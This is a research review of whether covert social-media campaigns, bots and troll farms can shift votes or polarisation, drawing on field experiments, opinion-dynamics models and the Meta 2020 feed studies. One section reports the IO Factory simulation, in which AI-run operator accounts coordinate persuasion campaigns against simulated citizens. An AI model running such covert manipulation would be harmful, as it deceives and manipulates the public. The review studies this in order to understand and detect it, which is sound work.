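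Two other sets of experiments measured behaviour rather than survey answers. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned online ads to voting precincts, delivered more than 1.1 million impressions, and found only a small effect on official vote shares. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials of ads that encouraged under-registered groups to register. The ads reached many people and got plenty of engagement, but had no detectable effect on registration.

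### Are trusted personalities more persuasive?

People scroll past ads, but many watch the same video creators for months and come to feel they know them. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some of these creators talked mainly about politics, while others covered subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally raised a political issue. One comparison group followed creators who avoided politics, and another received no recommendations.

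To get people to watch, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. The main results concern this group, who watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or about 55 to 75 in all. Their policy views moved to the left by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation compared with people who followed non-political creators, but their turnout didn't change. Those assigned the mainly political creators became several percentage points more likely to say they had voted, or would vote, for Kamala Harris.

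An effect of several points on vote choice is far larger than any ad experiment found near a presidential election. But part of the gap between groups arose because participants who followed non-political creators moved to the right. The researchers think those people spent more time on social networks when conservative content was doing well. Participants also reported their own votes for Harris, and after months of answering quizzes, they may have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

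The experiment provides some evidence that trust matters as well as the amount of content. Similar political messages sent to another group by email and text generally had smaller effects than the videos. Participants rated the mostly non-political creators as more informative and trustworthy, and these creators influenced views almost as much with far fewer political videos. But participants had to pay more attention to the videos than to the texts, and trust wasn't assigned at random. A fair test would have the same person deliver the same message to followers and to strangers.

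Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be too low, since people who choose a creator should feel a stronger bond than people who are paid to watch. That's plausible, but people who choose a political creator also tend to agree with them already, so fewer of them are left to persuade. An operator who wants this kind of influence has to build an audience or hire someone who has one.

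In 2024 the US Justice Department alleged that Russian money was funding Tenet Media, an outlet that published well-known right-wing creators. The Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?* (2024) cites an analysis by Jennifer Allen, a researcher on digital persuasion, who found that Tenet's videos reached fewer people, contained less pro-Russian content and were less polarising than those of Fox News or Tucker Carlson. Although their followers trusted them, the creators apparently did little to use that trust on Russia's behalf.

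### When messages work better

In a general election, most voters learn what they want to know from the party name beside each candidate. Kalla and Broockman find larger effects where voters lack that cue. In ballot measures, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average was 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +10.4. Working America's visits before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia raised support for its candidate by about 11 points.

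In North Carolina in 2016, the group's canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left a leaflet that also covered a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot didn't list parties. The conversations had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate race, but the leaflet raised support for the group's preferred judge by about nine points. That figure is probably too high, because some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey. Still, a larger effect in the judicial race is what one would expect if voters rely on party labels when they have them.

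New information can also move voters if it reaches those who care about it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of these voters believed the Republican senator was on their side, and the letters explained that he didn't consistently support abortion rights. His opponent gained about four points among the recipients. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and most politicians don't hold a position that surprising on an issue that important.

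People who know less have more to learn from a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that NTV's broadcasts had the largest effect on Russians with little political knowledge, and that ads for a new yogurt had much more influence on households that had never bought it than on those that had. So a small campaign has its best chances in a referendum, or in a primary or local race with little-known candidates, and some of its worst in a general election for president, which gets most of the attention.

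### How quickly persuasion fades

Messages sent long before an election often seem to work at first. In the experiments Kalla and Broockman collected, contact more than two months ahead moved people by an average of 2.1 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, though the confidence interval just included zero. They found four experiments in which researchers measured the effect again later. Effects are in percentage points, and a dash means that nobody measured the effect.

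| Message | Sent early, measured at once | Sent early, measured later | Sent close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, race for governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, Washington state legislative race | 5.8 | 1.9 | – |

All four immediate effects were statistically significant, and none of the later ones were. The effect of the Texas ads disappeared within a week.

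Some of this decline may appear only because small experiments often exaggerate effects. When the first measurement is too high, a second will usually be lower even if nobody has changed their mind. The early visits in Ohio moved support in the Senate race by 5.9 points but hardly affected the presidential race, which suggests that the 5.9 points were partly luck. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the decline in all four cases.

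The effects of social media posts seem to follow a similar course. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) compared 92,211 survey responses before the 2020 US House elections with the tweets of members running for re-election. After days when a member's tweets only blamed political opponents or institutions for bad outcomes, support for that member rose by about one point over the next week, but the gain faded within two weeks. Members chose when to tweet, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but support hadn't been rising before those days.

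Political messages may affect views on policy for longer than they affect choices between candidates. More than a third of the tuition video's effect remained after five weeks. In the creators experiment, effects on political attitudes were weaker in January than around the election, but participants who had followed the progressive creators still gave more of their donations to liberal causes.

Early posts reach voters who are easier to move, but most of the effect fades by election day. Late posts have less time to fade, but by then most voters have heard the arguments and made up their minds. Early voting eases this problem slightly. In a test they hadn't planned, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Acronym's effects were largest among people who voted early. The Internet Research Agency began posting about American politics long before November 2016, so most of its early work was probably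 wasted unless it kept reaching the same people.

### Would covert messages do better or worse?

The campaign experiments above used messages from real campaigns and advocacy groups. None randomly exposed voters to fake accounts, so applying the results to covert campaigns means guessing how much the differences between covert and open campaigns matter.

The most obvious difference is that the sender is hidden. Voters may discount an ad from a party but trust a post from someone who seems to be a neighbour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe evidence that people sometimes discount messages in this way. Newspaper endorsements influenced readers only when a paper backed a candidate it wouldn't normally support. But small investors followed the advice of financial analysts whose employers did business with the companies they were recommending, while large investors ignored it. Hiding the source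 doesn't help with people who wouldn't have discounted the message. How much it helps with other voters is an open question.

A liar can also invent the sort of surprising news that made the Oregon letters effective, but none of these experiments tested invented news. Most of the evidence on false claims is about who sees them. A review cited by the Reuters Institute found that their audience is narrow, as did the studies of Twitter in 2016. A narrow audience limits how many votes false claims can move, but we can learn little from this evidence about how a false claim affects an undecided voter who has never heard of the candidate.

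Repetition is the best tested of the possible advantages, at least for open campaigns. Acronym's 754 impressions per person produced only small changes in turnout, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite several studies in which repeating the same ad brought diminishing returns. Unlike Acronym, covert operators can make one message seem to come from fifty unconnected people. In some theories of persuasion, people treat each repetition of the same information as new evidence. The ad experiments don't test whether this happens when the sources seem unconnected, because viewers know that the same campaign is behind every repetition.

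Covert campaigns probably target voters less well than open ones. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state, Working America gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations by using early experiments to find persuadable voters than it would have by relying on polls and intuition. A troll farm can see likes but not votes, so it may end up writing for its fans, as the Internet Research Agency's audience of strong Republicans suggests. But the parties' own ads in 2020 also mostly reached their own supporters, so the disadvantage may be smaller than it seems.

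Weak content might matter even less than professional ads. Coppock and colleagues found similar effects across 49 ads with very different messages, but they tested only prominent ads by professionals, so the result may not extend to clumsy foreign memes. Those ads were also about the candidates, while only about 8% of the Internet Research Agency's tweets were about the election.

The largest known difference between the Russian campaign on Twitter and Acronym's ad campaign is the number of messages per person. Nine in ten of the Twitter users whom Eady and colleagues studied had an average of about ten Russian posts in their feeds over eight months. Acronym's targets received about 75 ads for each of those posts in the same length of time. Diminishing returns would make the difference in effect smaller than the difference in number, and a post from an apparent friend may persuade as much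 as several ads. But a covert post would still have to be many times as persuasive as an Acronym ad for ten posts to match Acronym's campaign, which itself changed very few people's behaviour.

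## Can a campaign's influence spread beyond the people it reaches?

The experiments on ads, leaflets and canvassing mostly measure changes among people who received a message. If each person a campaign influenced went on to influence a few friends, a small campaign could have a much larger effect than the size of its audience suggests.

### Turnout spreads between close friends

The best evidence that a campaign's influence can spread beyond the people it reaches comes from Facebook. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a reminder to vote on every adult American who opened the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million users saw the reminder at the top of their feeds, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the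 button. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures of friends, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72. The reminder without faces had an estimated effect of zero.

Users were chosen at random to see the message, so the team could also compare the friends of people who saw it with the friends of people who didn't. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user became about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. "Close" meant the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site, or about 10 of the average user's 149 friends. Showing the message to the other 139 had no detectable effect on whether the user voted.

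Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. Both totals may be too low because they leave out any effect on users the researchers couldn't match to a voting record. The indirect total is also imprecise. If the message had no effect on friends, 95% of per-friend estimates would still fall between −0.18 and +0.17 percentage points by chance. If the real estimate has a similar margin of error, the indirect total could be between about 60,000 and 500,000.

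Facebook repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voting records and found that the message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.44) after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. The unadjusted difference, 0.17 points, wasn't statistically significant. Each close friend assigned the message added about 0.1 points to a user's turnout. The message produced an estimated 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends, so friends again accounted for most of the effect, although the ratio of total to direct votes fell from nearly six to three.

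### Why a covert campaign can't easily copy this

Facebook showed the reminder to people of all parties, so the extra votes wouldn't have helped either side much. To change a result, somebody would have to show it mainly to one candidate's supporters. If Facebook had sent it to 500,000 Clinton supporters in Michigan in 2016, and all their close friends supported her too, she would have gained about 11,000 votes at the 2010 rates, slightly more than Trump's lead in the state. At the 2012 rates, which are probably the better guide because they come from a presidential election, she would have gained about 3,700.

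A troll farm can only post in the feed; it can't put a banner at the top of everyone's page. The 2012 experiment tested something close to this by showing some users ordinary feed posts saying that their friends had voted. These posts had no detectable effect on the close friends of the people assigned to see them. The direct effect on the people assigned to see them was uncertain, at 0.10 points with an interval from −0.06 to +0.26. Jones and colleagues note that the feed posts also lacked the banner's button and its link to polling places, so position on the page may not explain the whole difference between the banner and the posts.

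The reminder also worked through people users knew, and a fake account has no close friends. Real users can share its posts with their own friends, and most of the Russian posts of 2016 reached people through retweets. But sharing a stranger's meme is a much weaker signal than telling your friends that you have voted.

The Facebook experiments' request to vote was unusual because almost nobody objects to voting. A user who says "I voted" is unlikely to meet a friend who argues for staying at home, so the influence runs mostly one way. But someone persuaded by a covert post to support a candidate will meet friends who disagree, and they may reverse the effect. Neither Facebook experiment measured whether a preference for a candidate spreads between friends, so applying their multipliers to covert persuasion would be a guess. A false voting date might spread further, since people share practical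 information to be helpful, but a friend who knows the right date can correct it.

### A model in which people copy each other

Researchers have no field experiment on the spread of covert persuasion, so they rely heavily on models. The simplest is the voter model, in which each person holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies the opinion of a random person. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) adds "zealots" who never change their opinion, a description that fits a campaign's fake accounts well.

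Take N people and Z bots that all support candidate A. Whenever a person updates, they pick one of the other accounts at random and adopt its opinion. People who copy each other cause no net change on average, because a B supporter is as likely to copy an A supporter as the reverse. Copying the bots goes only one way. In each round of updates, a share Z ÷ (N + Z) of B's remaining supporters happen to pick a bot and switch to A, and none switch back because of a bot. B's support therefore shrinks by a constant proportion:

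**B's share after t updates per person = starting share × e^(−Zt/(N+Z))**

With 100 bots, a million people split evenly and 100 updates each, the exponent is −0.01. B's share falls from 50% to about 49.5%, which changes the margin by about one percentage point and would be enough to decide a very close election.

Most of this half-point shift comes from assuming that people believe whatever they see. Over 100 updates, a typical B supporter has about a 1% chance of copying a bot, and anyone who copies one switches immediately. That gives about 5,000 direct conversions, which account for the whole shift. Converts pass the opinion on, but others convert them back just as often, so on average this spreading adds nothing to the total. If people copied a bot only a hundredth as readily as they copied a person, the shift would be 0.005 points.

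Chance also moves opinion in this model, because more people may happen to copy A than B. After 100 updates, this random drift is typically about 0.7 points in a population of a million. That is more than the bots' effect, so an observer who saw only the final vote couldn't tell whether there had been any bots.

### Why everyone converts in the end

In the model, B's support eventually falls to zero, however few bots there are. But an election campaign lasts only a few months, and at one update a day, halving B's support would take 19 years. Reducing it to a single supporter would take about 360 years.

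The total conversion also depends on everyone except the bots remaining open to persuasion. Mobilia and colleagues show that if both sides have zealots, who never change their minds, opinion among everyone else settles, on average, at the ratio between the two groups of zealots. Real electorates include many loyal partisans. If 300,000 of the million people are zealots, split evenly, the 100 bots give A 150,100 zealots to B's 150,000. Support for A then rises by about 117 people, or 0.012 points, however long the campaign runs.

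*Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with softer loyalties, in which half the people prefer each side and switch towards their own side more readily than away from it. Enough bots acting as zealots can still bring everyone into agreement, but the paper's equations imply that they must make up more than a fifth of all accounts if people switch towards their preferred side twice as readily as away from it.

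Kitching and colleagues also vary how a group's influence depends on its size. In the basic model, a group with 1% of the population has 1% of the influence. If influence instead grows with the square root of size, that group has ten times as much influence per member. This gives a small campaign more influence, but it also protects the last supporters of the other side, who each become more influential as they become rarer. Under this rule, no number of bots short of the entire population can force agreement. They note that experiments with people have also found that influence grows less than proportionally with group size.

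The table applies these assumptions to the same 100 bots and million people.

| Assumption | Gain for the bots' side |
|---|---|
| Everyone copies at random, 100 updates each | 0.5 points |
| The same, with unlimited time | All of the other side's supporters |
| People copy bots a hundredth as readily, 100 updates each | 0.005 points |
| 300,000 loyal partisans, split evenly, unlimited time | 0.012 points |
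| Influence grows with the square root of group size, unlimited time | 0.005 points |

### Tipping points

In some other models and experiments, a minority has almost no lasting effect until it reaches a certain size, after which it wins over nearly everybody. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired participants at random and showed them a face to name. Pairs earned money if they both gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a few people told to insist on another.

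In five groups, the committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where the minority made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others had adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. Participants had no reason to care which name won, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Voters usually do care who wins, and they lose nothing by disagreeing with the majority in a secret ballot. If elections had a similar tipping point, a small campaign would be far below it, and its few converts would probably revert, as converts did in the groups that failed to tip.

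A much smaller minority might change which opinions people are willing to express. According to spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated this process in a highly polarised network in *Are social bots a real threat?* They found that bots making up as little as 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and how densely the network was connected.

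Two per cent of a whole platform is still a lot of accounts. The 3,841 Internet Research Agency accounts that Twitter identified were equal to about 0.0075% of its adult American users in 2016, and 2% would have been about a million. But in a local discussion with 1,000 participants, 2% would be only 20 bots. So the result is most relevant to small communities, where a campaign can more easily be a large presence. Even there, the model is about what people say in public, and somebody who stops defending a candidate online can still vote for them.

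### The position of the bots

A campaign might need fewer accounts if it puts them in the right places in the network. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a voting game with 2,520 people. Each game had 24 players in two equal parties. For four minutes, players could change their votes while watching a poll of a few other players. A player earned the most if their own party got at least 60% of the vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did, so losing was better than deadlock.

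Electoral gerrymandering packs one party's voters into a few districts, where many of their votes are wasted. Influence in a network can be wasted in the same way if one party's members mostly influence people who already agree with them, while the other party's members are spread out so that they just tip the balance for as many people as possible. The researchers changed only who could see whose voting intentions. When the network favoured one party in this way, that party won 57% of the vote on average, although both parties had the same number of members and each person's intentions were visible to the same number of people.

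Bots that never changed their votes could produce a similar imbalance. Six well-placed bots gave their party an average of 53% of the vote, a statistically significant shift, but the party's advantage in reaching 60% wasn't significant. When both parties had bots, every game ended in deadlock, compared with a little under half of games on a balanced network without bots.

The six bots made up a quarter of the players, and the researchers knew exactly who could see whom. The players also had a financial reason to follow the poll. An operator on a real network controls a far smaller share of the accounts and knows much less about who sees whom. Still, Stewart and colleagues found imbalances of a similar size in online political discussions before US elections. This shows that real networks can have the structure that mattered in the game, but not that real voters respond to it as the players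 did.

Keijzer and Mäs (2021) conclude in *The strength of weak bots* that a bot may spread its message further if it has fewer contacts and posts less often. They simulated 144 people and one bot. Each person held three beliefs, and the more beliefs two people shared, the more likely one was to adopt a further belief from the other. The bot had one belief that nobody else held at the start.

A bot with many contacts that posted constantly soon made those contacts very similar to itself. Their friends then had little in common with them and stopped listening, so the bot's belief spread no further. A quieter bot changed its contacts slowly, so they stayed similar enough to their friends to pass the belief on.

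If this happens on real networks, the heavy concentration of Russian posts in 2016 was a weakness, because the 1% of users who received most of them would have been poor at persuading anybody undecided. Studies that look only at people in direct contact with trolls, as Bail and colleagues did, would also miss most of the effect. But Keijzer and Mäs call their idea "a largely untested hypothesis", and the model greatly exaggerates what any bot can do. Even the busiest and best-connected bots, which did worst, converted more than half the population on average. The simulated people had no other source of information, and each run continued until nobody could change any further. The model may help to compare one bot with another, but it can't be used to estimate how many voters either would persuade.

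*Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), another simulation study, found that getting into a critical fraction of the network matters more than producing attention-grabbing content. This fits the case of Doppelgänger's fake accounts, which posted in bulk but apparently got few real users to respond. Getting real people to follow a fake account takes time, even for a campaign that can easily buy a large volume of posts.

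Some evidence from real users suggests that interacting with bots changes what people write. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) compared Twitter users who interacted with bots during the 2019 Extinction Rebellion climate protests with similar users who didn't. Those who had interacted with bots wrote more negatively afterwards. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, and a more negative tone doesn't mean that anyone's vote changed, but the finding makes it harder to dismiss bots as accounts that only talk to each other.

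### What simulated citizens can show

AI models now let researchers replace the simple rules of these simulations with artificial people who read and write posts. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network of 10,000 citizens, each with a persona and a place in the network. To simulate a campaign, they added 1,000 accounts controlled by AI "operators", which planned the campaign, published posts, joined conversations and adjusted their tactics under the direction of an AI manager. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators.

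One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Compared with runs without operators, it raised trust by 0.130 and support by 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three differences were statistically significant.

These figures depend on how persuadable the simulated citizens were, which the researchers largely decided in advance. When a citizen sees a post, another AI model rates how relevant and persuasive it is. A formula then calculates how far the citizen's opinion moves by multiplying that rating by the citizen's trust in the source, a weight for repeated exposure and an "update rate", among other things. Doubling the update rate doubles how far a given post moves an opinion, unless the opinion reaches the end of the scale. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the exposures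 that the system evaluated changed a citizen's opinion at least slightly. In field experiments before general elections, contact from a campaign changed the vote of about one person in 800 on average. A slight change of opinion is a different outcome from a changed vote, but it is hard to believe that real people are as impressionable as the simulated ones.

Statistical significance also means little here. It shows that the operators made a consistent difference inside the simulator, but researchers can make almost any consistent difference significant by running the simulation more times. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

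The simulator is more useful for following a campaign from start to finish, because it records every post, who saw it and what changed afterwards. Researchers could use these records to test whether a detection method finds a coordinated campaign, or to see which assumption a forecast depends on most. About half of the citizens had a recorded interaction with an operator, but citizens relayed little of the material themselves. So in this simulation the operators, who made up one in eleven accounts, did most of the spreading. This doesn't establish whether swarms of AI accounts can do the same on real networks.

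Experiments with real people avoid the need to simulate how people think. *Using impression data to improve models of online social influence* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 287 Americans to use an artificial social network for five days. The researchers assigned 40 of them to run four to eight accounts each, without the others knowing, while 87 only observed. This is much closer to a covert campaign than a simulation is, though people paid to use an unfamiliar website may not behave as they do among friends.

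The share of accounts that the campaign controls is one of the clearest differences between this research and the campaign of 2016.

| Setting | Accounts under the campaign's control | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | 25% | Real people, paid to play |
| Centola and colleagues, groups that tipped | 25–31% | Real people, paid to match |
| Olejnik and colleagues | 9% | AI models |
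| Ross and colleagues | 2–4% | Simple simulated people |
| Keijzer and Mäs | 0.7% | Simple simulated people |
| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | about 0.0075% | Real users |

### How a few accounts can reach many people

A campaign with few accounts can still get a large audience if others pass its posts on. Suppose each person who sees a post causes, on average, R more people to see it. The total audience is then

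**total audience = first viewers ÷ (1 − R)**

as long as R is below 1. If 10,000 people see a post at first and R is 0.5, it eventually reaches 20,000. If R is 0.9, it reaches 100,000. Above 1, it keeps growing until it runs out of new people. Most of a campaign's reach therefore depends on what other users, the platform and the press do with its posts.

A very small number of users share most of the fake news on Twitter. Keijzer and Mäs note that 0.1% of users shared 80% of the fake news in the data that Grinberg and colleagues collected there in 2016. In a 2024 study of the 2020 election, Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that about 2,100 "supersharers", or 0.3% of more than 660,000 registered voters on Twitter, shared 80% of the fake news. The supersharers seemed to be people who retweeted by hand for hours, not bots, and their posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the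 platform.

An operator who supplies supersharers with material gets free distribution to people who chose to follow them. But 5.2% of voters on Twitter is a small part of an electorate. If the same share had applied in Michigan in 2016, when about a fifth of adults used Twitter, supersharers would have reached about 52,000 of the state's voters. More than one in ten of those voters would have had to switch to account for Trump's lead. People who follow a supersharer of partisan stories have usually already decided which party to support.

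Ranking algorithms can raise R. Most large networks show users the posts they seem most likely to engage with, judging partly by early likes and shares, which a campaign can fake. Keijzer and Mäs cite an analysis of 14 million tweets in which bots mostly tweeted among themselves but played an important part in the early spread of articles from unreliable sources. Fake engagement can therefore help a campaign even if it impresses no one, as long as it leads the algorithm to show the post to more real users.

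The effect tends to fade if real users ignore the post, because the algorithm also uses their behaviour to rank it. Personalised ranking also tends to show a partisan post to people who already agree with it, since they are the most likely to engage. An algorithm can therefore increase a campaign's audience many times over while adding few people whose votes are in doubt.

Journalists can take a post to a more mixed audience. *The Twitter Exploit* found that nearly all the major news outlets it searched had embedded the Russian trolls' tweets in at least one story. Readers of those stories hadn't chosen to follow a troll, and some must have been undecided. They also saw the tweet on the page of a news organisation they trusted, usually presented as an example of what ordinary Americans thought.

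But a news story that quotes one tweet exposes readers to it only briefly. If a million Michigan voters had read such a story, and it had worked as well as the average campaign contact near a general election, about 1,300 of them would have switched. Reversing Trump's lead there would have taken 5,353 switchers. To make up the difference, the press would probably have had to cover the material day after day, as it did with the hacked emails.

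## Does social media polarise people, and could a small campaign do so?

A campaign that changes no votes could still make citizens angrier with each other. The Internet Research Agency's posts stoked racial divisions, so creating such anger was probably one of its aims. Whether a small campaign can do this depends partly on whether social networks polarise their users. Researchers have tested that by paying people to stay off Facebook, rearranging users' feeds, and comparing places that took up Twitter or mobile internet early with places that did so later.

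### Dislike and disagreement

Issue polarisation is how far apart the parties' supporters are on policy. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the opposing one. Either can occur without the other. For example, two neighbours can agree on most policies and still despise each other's party.

Researchers usually measure these feelings with a "thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Some studies measure only feelings about the other party, so they miss any change in how people feel about their own.

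Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, combine three gaps between people's views of the two parties into one index: how they rate each party's supporters, how they rate its candidates, and how smart they think its members are. To measure issue polarisation, they ask about eight subjects in the news in 2020, such as policing and mask requirements. They count an answer as more polarised the further it leans towards the respondent's own party.

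They also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Facebook opened in 2004, so it can't have started the trend, though it may have added to it. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a common misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarisation, but social media could still be a smaller cause.

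### Paying people to leave

An experiment before the 2018 midterm elections suggested that Facebook polarised people. Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited 2,897 users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In the results, published in 2020, issue polarisation fell by 0.10 standard deviations among those who deactivated. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

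Allcott and a larger team ran a much bigger test before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that removed political ads from some users' feeds. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% got $150 to stay off it for the last six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so the two groups' time off the platform differed by five weeks.

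Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062. The estimate for Instagram was nearly the same. Neither was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. They could rule out an effect on issue polarisation larger than 0.04 standard deviations, which is less than half the 2018 effect. They suggest that people may see so much about politics during a presidential election that losing one source makes little difference, or that views on the issues in the 2020 survey may have responded differently.

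If the estimate of 0.031 is right, leaving Facebook for five weeks undid about a year and a half of the long-term trend. That may understate the effect of giving up all social media, since people who left Facebook spent about ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps.

In the experiment, leaving Facebook also lowered Trump's margin over Biden by 2.6 points, based on how participants said they had voted. This result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. An effect that large would matter in many elections, but some of it is probably due to chance, because participants' opinions of Trump hardly changed. Allcott and colleagues calculate that such a small change in opinion would normally go with a shift of about 0.8 points in the margin.

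### Rearranging the feed

Three other experiments in the collaboration kept people on the platforms but changed what they saw for three months, beginning in late September 2020.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, tested a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, on more than 20,000 Facebook users and more than 20,000 Instagram users. People with this feed spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual ranked feed. On Facebook, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the amount of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Neither kind of polarisation changed significantly.

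A companion study by many of the same researchers, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of its roughly 23,000 Facebook users. These users saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but Iyer reports no significant difference in polarisation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that people become polarised in "echo chambers", where they hear mostly from their own side. Facebook showed about half of the study's 23,377 users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, which cut the share of such posts from 54% to 36%. The change had no measurable effect on affective polarisation or on seven other political attitudes. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations,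 and most of their estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

The experiment that cut like-minded sources is good evidence against the echo-chamber theory, but much weaker evidence about the effect of hostile posts, because it barely changed how many hostile posts people saw. It reduced uncivil content from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or by about one post a day. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content more, but it also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, which could have cancelled out the benefit.

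Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it because they didn't want to risk polarising anyone. They warn that adding such content might do more harm than removing it does good. A campaign adds content, so their study didn't test the effect a campaign might have.

### Emergency changes during the experiments

Meta was changing the ordinary feed while the researchers were using it as their comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on election day.

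Guess and colleagues reported that people saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but didn't mention the emergency changes. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects users from misinformation, when some of that protection was temporary.

A rough calculation suggests that Meta's changes explain only part of the difference. The ranked feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. Reversing a 24% cut would raise the 59 to about 78, still 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. This correction is too large in one respect, because the drop affected only part of the three months, but it may be too small if, as Bagchi and colleagues suspect, a surge in election misinformation hid some of the effect of the changes. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

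In its defence, Guess's team acknowledged in its original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The critics make the narrower complaint that the comparison feed changed partway through and nobody told the readers.

The criticism matters for polarisation because an unusually calm comparison feed makes it harder for any experiment to show an improvement. It applies to all three feed experiments, which ran until late December. It hardly affects the deactivation study, which ended the day after the election, although most exact dates of Meta's changes aren't public. According to Iyer, Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

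### Experiments on X without the company's help

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) focused on the posts that seem most likely to make people dislike the other party. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and had at least some politics in their feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to an AI model, which checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

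After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. Afterwards, these participants rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). In the other, with 529 people, it added an average of 11 hostile posts a day from the participant's own side, which made feelings towards the opposing party 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8). About three-quarters of all participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

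Each interval only just excludes zero, but the two experiments support each other because they shifted feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions. They also differ from the Meta studies in how much hostility they changed. About 11% of the posts in these users' feeds were hostile to begin with, and the extension removed nine-tenths of them.

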